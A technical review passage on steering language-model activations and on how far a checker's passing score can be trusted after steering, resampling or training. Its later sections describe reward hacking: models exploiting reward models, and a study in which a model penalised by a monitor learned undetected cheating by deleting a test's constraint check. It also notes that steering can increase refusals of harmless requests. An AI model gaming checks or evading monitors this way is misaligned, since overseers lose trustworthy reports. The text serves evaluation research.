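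Value models need a lot of data. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that RE-Control used 349,000 prompts to collect activations, replies and rewards. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps RE-Control's network and editing procedure but also trains the value model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Self-Control of LLM Behaviors by Compressing Suffix Gradient into Prefix Controller* (2024) avoids a separate checker by having the model evaluate its own reply. The method adds the gradient of that evaluation to the stored keys and values, which Plug and Play Language Models also changed.

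| Method | Gradient used to find the direction | Gradient during generation | Differentiates a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | None | No | No |
| GrAInS | Of the generator's log-probabilities | No | No |
| K-Steering | Of a probe's logits | Yes | Yes |
| RE-Control | Of a value model's prediction | Yes | Yes |

RE-Control changes only the final activation, from which one linear layer computes the logits, the scores for the next word. Adding u to that activation adds W·u to the logits, where W is the layer's weight matrix. RE-Control is therefore close to BOLT, which adds biases to the logits, and it affects later text only through the words the model generates. K-Steering changes activations at an earlier layer, so an unnatural activation passes through many more layers.

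### When a gradient is just a fixed vector

A linear probe computes the logit w·h + b, where h is the activation and w is a list of weights. The gradient of this logit with respect to h is w for every activation, so following it means adding a fixed vector. If the operator differentiates the probability σ(w·h + b) instead, the direction is still w and only the length of the step changes. An older method, inference-time intervention (ITI), takes its vector from a linear classifier and adds it without computing a gradient during generation.

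A probe's weights can still point in a different direction from the difference in means. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. They average 1 and 0.1 in compliant texts and −1 and −0.1 in non-compliant texts, so the difference in means is (2, 0.2). Within each group, they follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The best linear probe divides each number's difference in means by its variance, which gives weights of 2 and 20.

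| Activation | First number | Second number | Probe's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average non-compliant text | −1 | −0.1 | −4 |
| After adding the difference in means | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| After following the gradient to the same logit | −0.96 | 0.296 | 4 |

Adding the difference in means turns an average non-compliant activation into an average compliant one. Following the gradient mostly changes the second number, because the logit is most sensitive to it. The resulting activation gets the same probe score, but its first number is still typical of non-compliant text and its second is about three times the compliant average.

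This holds generally for normally distributed data with the same spread in both groups. The gradient gives the shortest move that reaches a given logit, while the difference in means gives the shortest move relative to the natural spread of activations. If the spread is the same in every direction, the two moves point the same way. Otherwise the gradient gives more weight to directions in which activations hardly vary, as it did in linear image classifiers that small pixel changes could fool.

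The steering direction can vary between activations only if the checker is nonlinear, like K-Steering's probe. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev and Pham, 2026) also allows the direction to vary, but without using a trained probe's gradients. It computes each push by comparing the current activation with two reference sets, and it reduces to the difference in means when the comparison is linear.

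### How much K-Steering's gradient adds

Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with CAA on three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, steering them towards six conversational tones and ten debating styles. For each method, they used the highest steering strength they found at which GPT-4o-mini still rated the text coherent. They measured the effect with a second classifier, which was trained on separate examples, took the final layer's activations as input and was not used for steering.

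K-Steering did better than CAA in all five combinations of model and dataset with a single target trait. It raised the second classifier's probability for that trait by 0.17 to 0.56, compared with 0.02 to 0.43 for CAA. With three target traits at once, both methods had little effect (at most 0.09).

The second classifier has the same design as the steering probe and takes activations as input instead of text, so it may share some of the probe's errors. Oozeer and colleagues therefore picked the traits on which the two methods' classifier scores differed most in each of 15 settings, and had a language model grade the text. K-Steering got the higher grade in 10 settings and CAA in 5. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.38 against 0.37. But these were the cases with the largest differences in classifier scores, so the five reversals suggest that a gain measured in activations often fails to show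 in the text.

The advantage also disappeared when both methods steered every layer. In six tests, CAA was clearly ahead twice and K-Steering once, and the other three were tied or nearly tied. K-Steering's gradient was better than the difference in means at removing six of ten debating styles, but none of the six tones.

Oozeer and colleagues also varied the number of gradient steps for one pair of debating styles. With small steps, results kept improving up to the limit of ten steps. With step sizes above 3, the text quickly became incoherent and the overall score fell to zero. These experiments compared K-Steering only with other steering methods, so it remains unclear whether an operator could do as well by drawing several replies and keeping the one the probe scores highest.

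### The activation manifold as a hypothesis

A common explanation for this collapse is that strong steering pushes activations off the activation manifold, the region where a model's ordinary activations lie. It is the counterpart of the manifold of natural images. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn the explanation into a formula. They consider activations on the straight line h + m·v, where m is the steering strength, and assume that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold. They call this reliability validity and model it as

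D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p).

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line meets the manifold, L sets how far the activation can move before validity drops much, and p controls how steeply validity falls after that. Positive and negative strengths have separate constants.

The formula predicts that preference, the model's leaning towards the wanted trait, follows (a·m + c)·D(m) + b, because steering raises preference directly while lost validity weakens the effect. It also predicts that utility, the model's ability to write a valid answer of either kind, follows D(m), up to a scale and an offset.

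For example, let m₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1 and a = 1, with b and c both zero:

| Strength m | Validity D(m) | Preference m·D(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Weak steering increases preference with almost no loss of utility. Beyond a strength of 2, stronger steering reduces both utility and the trait that the operator wanted.

To test the formula, Xu, Wu and colleagues wrote two matching answers to each prompt, one with the trait and one without. They measured preference as the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility as the log-odds of their combined probability. They fitted the curves across two instruction-tuned models, three tasks and seven kinds of intervention. Most fits had an R² above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit.

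The close fit is weaker evidence for the manifold than it looks. The analysis assumes the manifold, and it fits m₀ and L to the log-odds rather than measuring them as distances. The preference curve has nine such fitted constants, so it could match many smooth rises and falls. Utility counts only the two prepared answers, so it falls when the model writes an equally good answer in other words. The curves also fit just as well when the intervention was fine-tuning the model's weights, so they may describe strong interventions in general.

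Xu, Wu and colleagues used the formula to develop a useful method, which trains a steering vector to widen the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. They tested it on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model grades how well steered text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. AxBench combines the three grades into a score from 0 to 2. With Gemma-2-9B, the trained vector scored 1.65, compared with 1.06 for the difference in means and 0.50 without steering. A trained fixed vector can therefore do much better than the difference in means without computing gradients during generation.

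### Moving steered activations back

If leaving the manifold is what damages the text, then returning the activation to it should repair the text. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tested this prediction. They trained a diffusion model on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model, in the same way that others train diffusion models on photographs. The repair has three steps:

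1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Mix the result half and half with random noise.
3. Remove the noise with the diffusion model in about 20 steps, and pass the result to the next layer.

Adding noise to the steered activation hides its fine detail, including whatever was unnatural about it, and the diffusion model then fills in typical detail. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the steering.

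Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, the same kind of measure as FID for images, to check how well the diffusion model had learned the manifold. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, activations that the best diffusion model generated from pure noise were 0.53 from real ones, while two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 5.93 and 2.60, so the diffusion model had more room to improve there. These distances compare generated activations with natural ones, so they don't measure how far steering moves an activation from the manifold.

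A language model graded the steered text for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the concept, at many steering strengths. With the repair, steering expressed more of the concept at the same fluency. This held for 500 directions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into many separate features) and for three personality traits. In a further test with positive sentiment, diffusion models trained with more computation gave better results. That is the best sign that the learned manifold matters, because if the repair only added noise or weakened the push, more training wouldn't improve the results.

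Strong steering still reduces fluency despite these gains. In one comparison, steering towards an "evil" persona scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, both at strength 3 with the repair and at strength 2 without it. The repair also takes a lot of computation. The diffusion model for the larger Llama has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times per repaired token, which is roughly eight times as much computation as Llama needs to produce the token.

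Luo and colleagues repaired fixed vectors. When steering uses a probe's gradient instead, a repair could serve the same purpose as the base model's log-probability in diffusion guidance, a term that K-Steering's update lacks. The repair would limit unnatural activations, but it would not change a natural activation that the probe wrongly scores as acceptable.

### Following curves instead of straight lines

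A straight path leaves the manifold if the manifold bends. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the days of the week form a loop. If the loop were a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.22 from the centre and 0.78 from the nearest point on the circle, so it would not resemble the activation for any day.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Linear steering from activation h₀ to h₁ uses the points

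(1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering uses

s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

where u₀ and u₁ are positions along the fitted curve and s converts a position into an activation.

They measured unnaturalness more directly than anyone else in this literature. They fitted a second curve through the unsteered model's answer probabilities and measured how far the steered probabilities strayed from it over the whole path.

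| Task | Linear steering | Manifold steering |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved path stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than linear steering did. With linear steering, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of some paths the model favoured unrelated words. The distances are between output probabilities, not activations. The outputs are also single words from concepts with a known order, whereas a rule such as "do not demean the customer" has no obvious sequence of examples to draw a curve through.

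Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path through natural outputs and used a gradient-based optimiser to find activations that would produce it. For days of the week, the activations it found matched the fitted activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. So a gradient search can lead towards the manifold when its target is a natural output instead of the highest possible score. However, the optimiser could change activations only along the 32 directions in which natural activations differ most, which helped the search.

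Steering along a straight line may be adequate over short distances. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) fitted curved paths for steering image generators and found that, for concepts such as hair curliness, the curved part accounted for 10–25% of the variation over the full range, and a straight line accounted for the rest. When the researchers fitted both methods on straight to wavy hair and then increased the steering strength beyond that range, the curved path produced curly and coily hair, while the straight one produced visible artifacts.

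Training can also produce curved paths. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network called FLAS, which takes a description of the wanted concept and moves each activation in three small steps, computing a new direction at each step. FLAS is trained to make the steered model better at predicting example texts, so it has no checker to exploit. Reducing the three steps to one lowered its AxBench score on new concepts from 1.02 to 0.84.

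### Effectiveness against fluency

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering harms fluency most systematically, in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They tested CAA, ITI and Linear AcT, which reshapes the whole distribution of activations, against prompting and light fine-tuning. None of the steering methods follows a nonlinear checker's gradient. They used four small models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

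In one task, the model had to bring a concept such as "carrot" into answers to general prompts such as "Tell a story". There were 60 concepts and 1,000 answers for each combination of concept, method and model, too many to grade by hand, so the researchers used a language model with 32 billion parameters as the grader. They compared its ratings with their own on about 1,200 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two sets of ratings scored 0.78 for the concept and 0.62 for fluency.

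In base models, steering that successfully introduced the concept substantially reduced fluency and often made the model ignore the prompt. Much of the damage was repetition. For example, one model steered towards carrots repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". CAA had the best balance of the three steering methods, but prompting and fine-tuning introduced the concept more reliably and kept the text fluent.

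For reducing toxicity, by contrast, all three steering methods did better than prompting and fine-tuning. This task is more relevant to a norm checker, which usually has to prevent certain outputs. However, Macocco and colleagues used fairly simple detoxifying prompts and acknowledge that more elaborate ones might do better.

Steering had little effect on instruction-tuned models. It barely increased the presence of the concept, and the answers were hard to tell from unsteered ones, although toxicity fell somewhat. The steering may have been too weak, since these models remained almost perfectly fluent. Oozeer and colleagues, who raised the strength until just before coherence suffered, changed the behaviour of instruction-tuned models, as did Xu, Wu and colleagues. Instruction tuning therefore probably makes a model harder to steer, but not impossible.

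The study also casts doubt on perplexity as a check on fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with graded fluency, because repetitive text is predictable and so gets a good perplexity score. The share of distinct words in a text, which is easy to compute, had a correlation of 0.81. This supports the human ratings in Plug and Play Language Models, which showed damage that perplexity had missed.

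The results on AxBench for prompting and fixed vectors are similar to those above. Jin and colleagues report the scores below, which come from tests with new prompts on concepts that the trained methods had seen in training.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference in means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| FLAS | 1.03 | 1.19 |

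FLAS also beat prompting on new concepts, by 0.25 on the smaller model but only 0.02 on the larger. On Gemma-2-9B, the difference-in-means method scored 0.32 in this comparison but 1.06 in tests by Xu, Wu and colleagues. They steered the same layer but used only ten concepts. A gap that large makes it risky to compare methods across papers.

### Lost capability

Some studies check for wider damage with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues report that CAA lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 17.78%, while GrAInS lowered it by 0.12%. GrAInS also improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 13.22%. On a similar test with images, another model lost 17.13% with CAA and 0.51% with GrAInS. Both methods add a fixed vector, so steering doesn't have to cause a large loss. The researchers attribute the smaller losses to GrAInS's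 focus on a few influential tokens and to the step that restores the activation's length.

CAA reduced accuracy much less in the K-Steering experiments, which used 171 MMLU questions. The largest drop was from 57.3% to 52.8%, and in one setting accuracy did not fall. K-Steering's average accuracy matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places in all six settings, some of which averaged across 20 combinations of tones. Such an exact match suggests that the steering hardly affected multiple-choice answers, so the results are only weak evidence of how it affects free-form writing.

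Macocco and colleagues make a similar objection to MMLU, which tests whether a model can recognise a fact, not how it writes. A chatbot could keep its MMLU score even if it started refusing harmless requests or giving circular answers to them. Steering can also weaken a model's safeguards, and Abdullaev and Pham list jailbreaking as one of the standard tasks for testing steering.

### Moderate, sparse and conditional steering

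Strong, constant steering causes most of the measured damage, and several results suggest that less is often enough. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, steered the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards seven types of question, including those about causes, evidence and alternatives. The prompt asked for a question on a given topic without naming the type. For five of the seven types, stronger steering produced more questions of the intended type while fluency and format stayed good. For four types, the share of questions that were of the intended type exceeded 90%. Questions about causes and about evidence deteriorated at lower strengths, and all types deteriorated at high ones.

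Morise can also measure deviation inside the model. A sparse autoencoder splits each activation into 65,536 features, and Morise records how often each feature is active in a set of texts. Comparing each feature's rate in steered and ordinary text, then adding up the results, gives a total divergence. A feature that is active in 10% of ordinary activations and 50% of steered ones contributes 0.10, and a feature with equal rates contributes nothing. This total is closer to a measured distance from the manifold than a fitted decay curve is. But it treats each feature separately, so it would miss an activation that combines common features in an unnatural way.

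Another option is to steer fewer tokens. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) chose at random, for each token, whether to add the steering vector. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. When steering towards fear or sadness, 70% of tokens gave over 75% of the full effect. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and repetition increased with the share of tokens steered.

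Eshraghi and colleagues chose the steering strength for steering every token and kept it the same when they steered fewer. Steering half the tokens may have been enough partly because steering all of them at that strength was more than necessary. If so, steering every token more weakly might also have worked. When they tuned the strength separately for each share of tokens, the best strength tended to rise as the share fell. All their steering methods also penalized repetition and limited the activations, so the text would probably have degraded more without these measures.

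Conditional steering intervenes only when it seems necessary. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) describes a method that uses each input's activations to decide whether to steer. *VISPA*, a system that Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built to express different human values, uses a probe's confidence to set the steering strength for each input, with the aim of steering only as much as the desired effect requires.

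For a linear probe, the smallest push that reaches a target logit is easy to calculate. Moving h along w by a distance d raises the logit by d·‖w‖. If ‖w‖ is 5 and the target is 2, an activation with a logit of −2 needs a move of 0.8, one with a logit of 1 needs 0.2, and one above the target needs none. An operator can combine this rule with the difference in means, using the probe's score to set the size of the push and the difference in means to set its direction. The probe's mistakes can then still cause too much or too little steering, but the direction no longer comes from the probe's gradient.

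## What a passing score proves after steering

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's replies break a rule, and a checker passes 5% of those and 99% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, 200 break the rule and 10 of those pass, along with 9,702 of the 9,800 compliant replies. A reply that passes therefore has a 10 in 9,712 chance of breaking the rule, or about 0.1%.

Suppose an operator steers the replies with this checker's gradient, and 95% of the violations then pass without any change in their content. That makes 190 violations among 9,892 passing replies, or 1.9%. The operator could have assumed nearly the same rate without running the checker.

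Bayes' rule shows what has changed. A pass multiplies the odds of a violation by

P(pass | violation) / P(pass | compliant).

For unsteered replies, this ratio is 0.05/0.99, or about 1/20. After steering, it is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so a pass barely changes the odds. The developer measured the 5% pass rate on unsteered replies, and steering towards a pass is likely to change it.

The 95% is an invented bad case. Steering can also work as intended and turn violations into compliant replies. Unfortunately, the pass rate looks the same either way:

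| | Replies that pass | Violations among passing replies |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.1% | 0.10% |
| Steering disguises 95% of violations | 98.9% | 1.92% |
| Steering corrects 95% of violations | 98.9% | 0.005% |

The last row assumes that the checker's error rates stay the same. Real steering probably does some of both, and we can't tell the proportion from the steering checker's pass rate.

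The rate of false passes depends on the generator even without steering. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 language models on programming problems whose original tests miss some bugs. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from the much stronger GPT-4o, whose mistakes are presumably subtler. Steering in effect creates a new generator, so an error rate measured before steering may not hold afterward.

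### Repeated tries and top scores

Rejection sampling at a fixed threshold avoids the problem for any single prompt. Every draft comes from the same unsteered distribution, so a draft that passes has the same 0.1% chance of breaking the rule whether it was the first or the fiftieth. Iyengar gives the exact formula. Let a be the chance that a draft both complies and passes, and s the chance that it passes. If the operator draws N drafts and returns one of those that pass, the result is a compliant reply with probability

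(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N).

More drafts raise the second factor, the chance that anything passes, but do not change a/s, which is 99.9% here. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) emphasises the drawback of this result, which is that no amount of resampling can make a passing answer more trustworthy.

Across many prompts, though, repeated tries make things worse. Suppose the 2% violation rate comes entirely from 2% of prompts, on which every draft breaks the rule. The operator redraws until a draft passes or the tries run out.

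| Maximum tries | Bad prompts that produce a pass | Violations among returned replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.10% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.29% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.81% |
| 64 | 96% | 1.93% |

On a bad prompt, any reply that passes is a violation, however many tries it took. Redrawing only makes such replies more common. Even without using a gradient, 64 tries leave the operator as badly off as the disguised violations do.

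Real prompts fall between these extremes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to the same problem and shows that a passing sample is more likely to be false when good samples are rare. With the example checker, a passing reply breaks the rule 4.8% of the time if half of the drafts do, and 71% of the time if 98% of them do.

The simplest fix is to stop after two or three tries and return a refusal or pass the request to a person. This rarely stops a prompt whose drafts all comply, since such a prompt fails twice in a row only once in 10,000 times. Stroebl and colleagues found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts on programming problems is often below ten.

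Choosing the highest-scoring draft instead of any passing draft makes the result depend on the upper tail of scores, where drafts can be better or worse than the average passing draft. In Iyengar's tests, picking the top combined score from many weak checkers gave 86–93% accuracy on competition mathematics, compared with about 81% for selection by judge models. On graduate-level science questions, the same rule gave about 43%, worse than the 46–49% from a single judge's verdict.

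### A held-out checker

One remedy is to evaluate the result with a second checker that took no part in the steering. If it is as accurate as the first checker is on ordinary replies, and the two checkers' errors are independent, it passes only 5% of the 190 disguised violations, and the risk after a reply passes both checkers drops back to 0.1%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, each checker multiplies the odds by its own ratio, provided that the errors are independent given whether the output is good.

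The risk depends mostly on that condition. If 40% of the disguised violations also pass the second checker, the risk is 0.8%, and if all of them do, the second checker adds almost nothing.

The held-out checker also has to stay out of tuning. An operator who tries 20 guidance strengths and keeps the one with the best held-out score is also selecting for that checker's errors, although far more weakly than by following its gradient. The checker should score the finished text, because a reward model's feedback is less reliable on relaxed text that lies far from any real word, as Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) warn in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*.

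### How far exploits transfer

The best measurements of shared errors come from studies of selection. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained a language model five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models using the same human preferences. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. One then picked the best of 64 summaries of online posts, and the others scored its choice.

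| Reward model doing the scoring | One summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that chose | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Different pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared when reward models from a different pretraining run did the scoring. Scoring with reward models from the same run revealed less than half of that overstatement. Even the lowest estimate of the gain may be too high, because all 25 models were trained on the same preference data and could share any errors in it.

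Eisenstein and colleagues trained generators with reinforcement learning, then evaluated them with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with a general language model that had not seen those preferences. They detected more reward hacking when they used the general model as the evaluator. This suggests that "held-out" is a matter of degree, and that a checker that differs only in its random seed is just slightly held out.

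Evidence is mixed on whether deliberate exploits transfer between reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write bad responses that would score high on a chosen reward model and low on a second one. One leading reward model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. These exploits transferred weakly or not at all to the other reward models, but the training had selected for exploits that don't transfer. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss an exploit that fools every reward model.

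*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, reports that responses optimised for one judge model also got the highest scores from judges not used in the training.

Judges can share errors even when nobody is optimising against them. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judge models. The average judge accepted about half of the wrong answers. If all eight had that error rate and erred independently, only about 15% of wrong answers would have fooled six or more.

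None of these experiments used a checker's gradient to steer generation. The closest evidence comes from discrete biasing and Universal Guidance, both of which looked worse on held-out measures than on the scores used for steering. These results show that a held-out checker can expose false gains, but not how many it misses.

### Ensembles

An operator with several checkers could instead steer with their average score. The gradient of that average is the average of the checkers' gradients, so averaging keeps the part they share, while their individual quirks partly cancel. If the quirks point in unrelated directions, averaging five checkers shrinks that part of the gradient to about 45% of its length (1/√5).

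Using several reward models instead of one improves selection modestly. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summary task, the best of 64 summaries beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90.0% with five from different runs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, takes such gains as a sign that some over-optimisation comes from the quirks of individual evaluators.

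Harder optimisation exploits the errors that remain. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length, but in a task that rewarded factual accuracy they became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided numerical errors. Every reward model in the ensemble scored these changes higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure with a panel of language models as evaluators, in which the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell.

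Large disagreement within an ensemble is still a good reason to inspect an output, though agreement is weak evidence that the output is fine. Bukharin and colleagues compared the disagreement between two reward models with the score from a stronger one, which stood in for true quality. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so disagreement was uninformative there, but it was −0.70 for their adversarial responses.

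### Human ratings

People can catch exploits that a judge model misses. Bukharin and colleagues asked human raters and two language models to compare adversarial responses with ordinary ones. For exploits of a reward model built on Llama, the human raters preferred the ordinary response 83% of the time, while the largest Llama model did so only 24% of the time. For exploits of the two other reward models, the same Llama judge preferred the ordinary response 99% and 82% of the time.

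I think it's plausible that the judge and the Llama-based reward model share blind spots. But the three sets of exploits also differed in kind, and gibberish buried in a long answer may be easy to overlook. The judge also had to prefer the ordinary response in both orders of presentation, which lowered its figures. Whatever the explanation, a judge from a different model family is safer.

Ratings are expensive, but detecting a serious failure doesn't take many. If the true rate of violations among passing replies is 1.9%, the chance of finding none in 155 randomly chosen replies is 5%. Confirming that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies with no violations. An operator can therefore test for the failure in the opening example with relatively few ratings, even if it can't collect enough to prove that the system is as safe as it was before steering.

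Human ratings are not fully independent of the checker, because the checker learned from human labels. If raters wrongly believed during training that the robotic hand had grasped the object, new raters who see the same camera angle will probably make the same mistake. Better evidence might require raters with more time, more information or relevant expertise.

### Training against a monitor

A checker can become uninformative even when only its verdicts are used. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent demonstration in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers into a target number. The model returned a solution and the code that tested it, and earned full reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number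 appears exactly once, or substituting an easier problem. A monitor flagged only the always-passing tests.

When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped writing tests that always pass. Instead, it deleted the constraint check in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before this training. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who trusted the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. In six simpler tasks with a much smaller model, the cheating that remained after penalising flagged attempts or removing them from training was almost entirely undetectable. In one task, the model could earn extra reward by using words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor missed "indeed", and the penalised model learned to use it constantly.

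Their alternative, gradient routing, keeps the monitor's verdict out of the reward. They add two sets of neurons to the model. Training on flagged attempts changes only one set, which the researchers delete after training. In the number task, the resulting cheating rate was 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before training.

These results concern training, where an undetected trick earns reward and becomes more common with every update. The monitors were simple rules with deliberate blind spots, and Ward and colleagues chose settings in which penalties produce this effect, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice. Best-of-N starts from an unchanged generator each time, so tricks can't build up this way.

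But filtering has a similar selection problem. In the opening example, it removes 190 of the 200 violations, and the remaining 10 are the ones the checker misses. Running the checker again on the passing replies would find nothing. The filter is still useful, but its own verdicts can't measure the violations that remain.

### Fluency and helpfulness

A method can also pass every compliance test and still ruin the chatbot. Perplexity may not reveal the damage, because repetitive text scores well on it. Once a passage has repeated a phrase a few times, a language model may give each next word a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of the repeated text is then 1/0.95, or about 1.05, far lower than that of good human prose.

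Perplexity also penalises good but unusual writing. Macocco and colleagues give the example of a fine-tuned model that described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer". The share of distinct words catches repetition much better, but they doubt it would detect the subtler damage that more sophisticated steering might cause.

Judge models can assess whether an answer makes sense and addresses the question, but they need to be checked against people on each measure separately. In Macocco and colleagues' study, the judge agreed with people less on whether an answer followed the instruction (0.46, where 1 is perfect) than on fluency (0.62). The judge gave full marks for following instructions 72% of the time, which makes it hard to tell methods apart on this measure. In the toxicity tests, it often returned no score for following instructions because of its safety guardrails.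 Those are the conversations that matter for a norm checker, and leaving them out could bias the comparison.

A checker for harmful content should give "I can't help with that" a perfect score, so strong steering can raise compliance by making the chatbot refuse more often. The operator therefore needs a separate test that sends harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds in a driveway, and counts the refusals. GGRO, for instance, refused more harmless requests than best-of-64, and its harmfulness score could not reveal this. Counting refusals still misses evasive answers such as "We value your patience", so the operator also needs to measure whether the customer got any help.

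### Comparing methods fairly

Every steering method has a setting that trades compliance against quality, so a comparison depends on where the experimenter sets it. Suppose two methods produce these results:

| Method | Passes steering checker | Passes held-out checker | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 98% | 3.4 |
| B, moderate strength | 99% | 90% | 3.6 |
| B, high strength | 99.9% | 98% | 2.9 |

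When both methods reach 98% on the held-out checker, A is clearly better. At the same steering score, B looks better because its text is more fluent, but B got part of that score by exploiting the checker, which barely reduces fluency and doesn't improve compliance. Matching on the steering score is still a good way to look for hidden damage, as in the image experiments, but it can't show how much fluency is lost for a given amount of real compliance.

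Another option is to compare methods at the same KL divergence from the base model, so that a gently applied method doesn't look safer merely because it changed the outputs less. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the base model than best-of-N did, and the larger reward model's scores eventually fell in the reinforcement learning runs. Without the KL figures, a reader might blame the algorithm for a drop that could be due to distance from the base model.

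For best-of-N with long replies, the bound ln N − (N − 1)/N is usually close enough. For a method that draws each word from altered probabilities, the operator can estimate the divergence by averaging

Σ log( q(word | earlier text) / p(word | earlier text) )

over many steered replies, where q is the steered probability, p is the base probability and the sum runs over the words of a reply. A gradient method with a divergence of 3.2 is then comparable to best-of-64. Methods such as SEA, which revise a whole reply and then convert it back into words, have no such q to plug in, so a held-out checker is the more practical basis for comparing them.

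KL divergence is also an average, so rare terrible replies barely affect it. If steering makes gibberish a million times more common, from one reply in a billion to one in a thousand, the divergence rises by only about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.014. Two methods can therefore have the same KL divergence but produce terrible replies at very different rates. An operator can detect this difference only by checking a large sample of replies.
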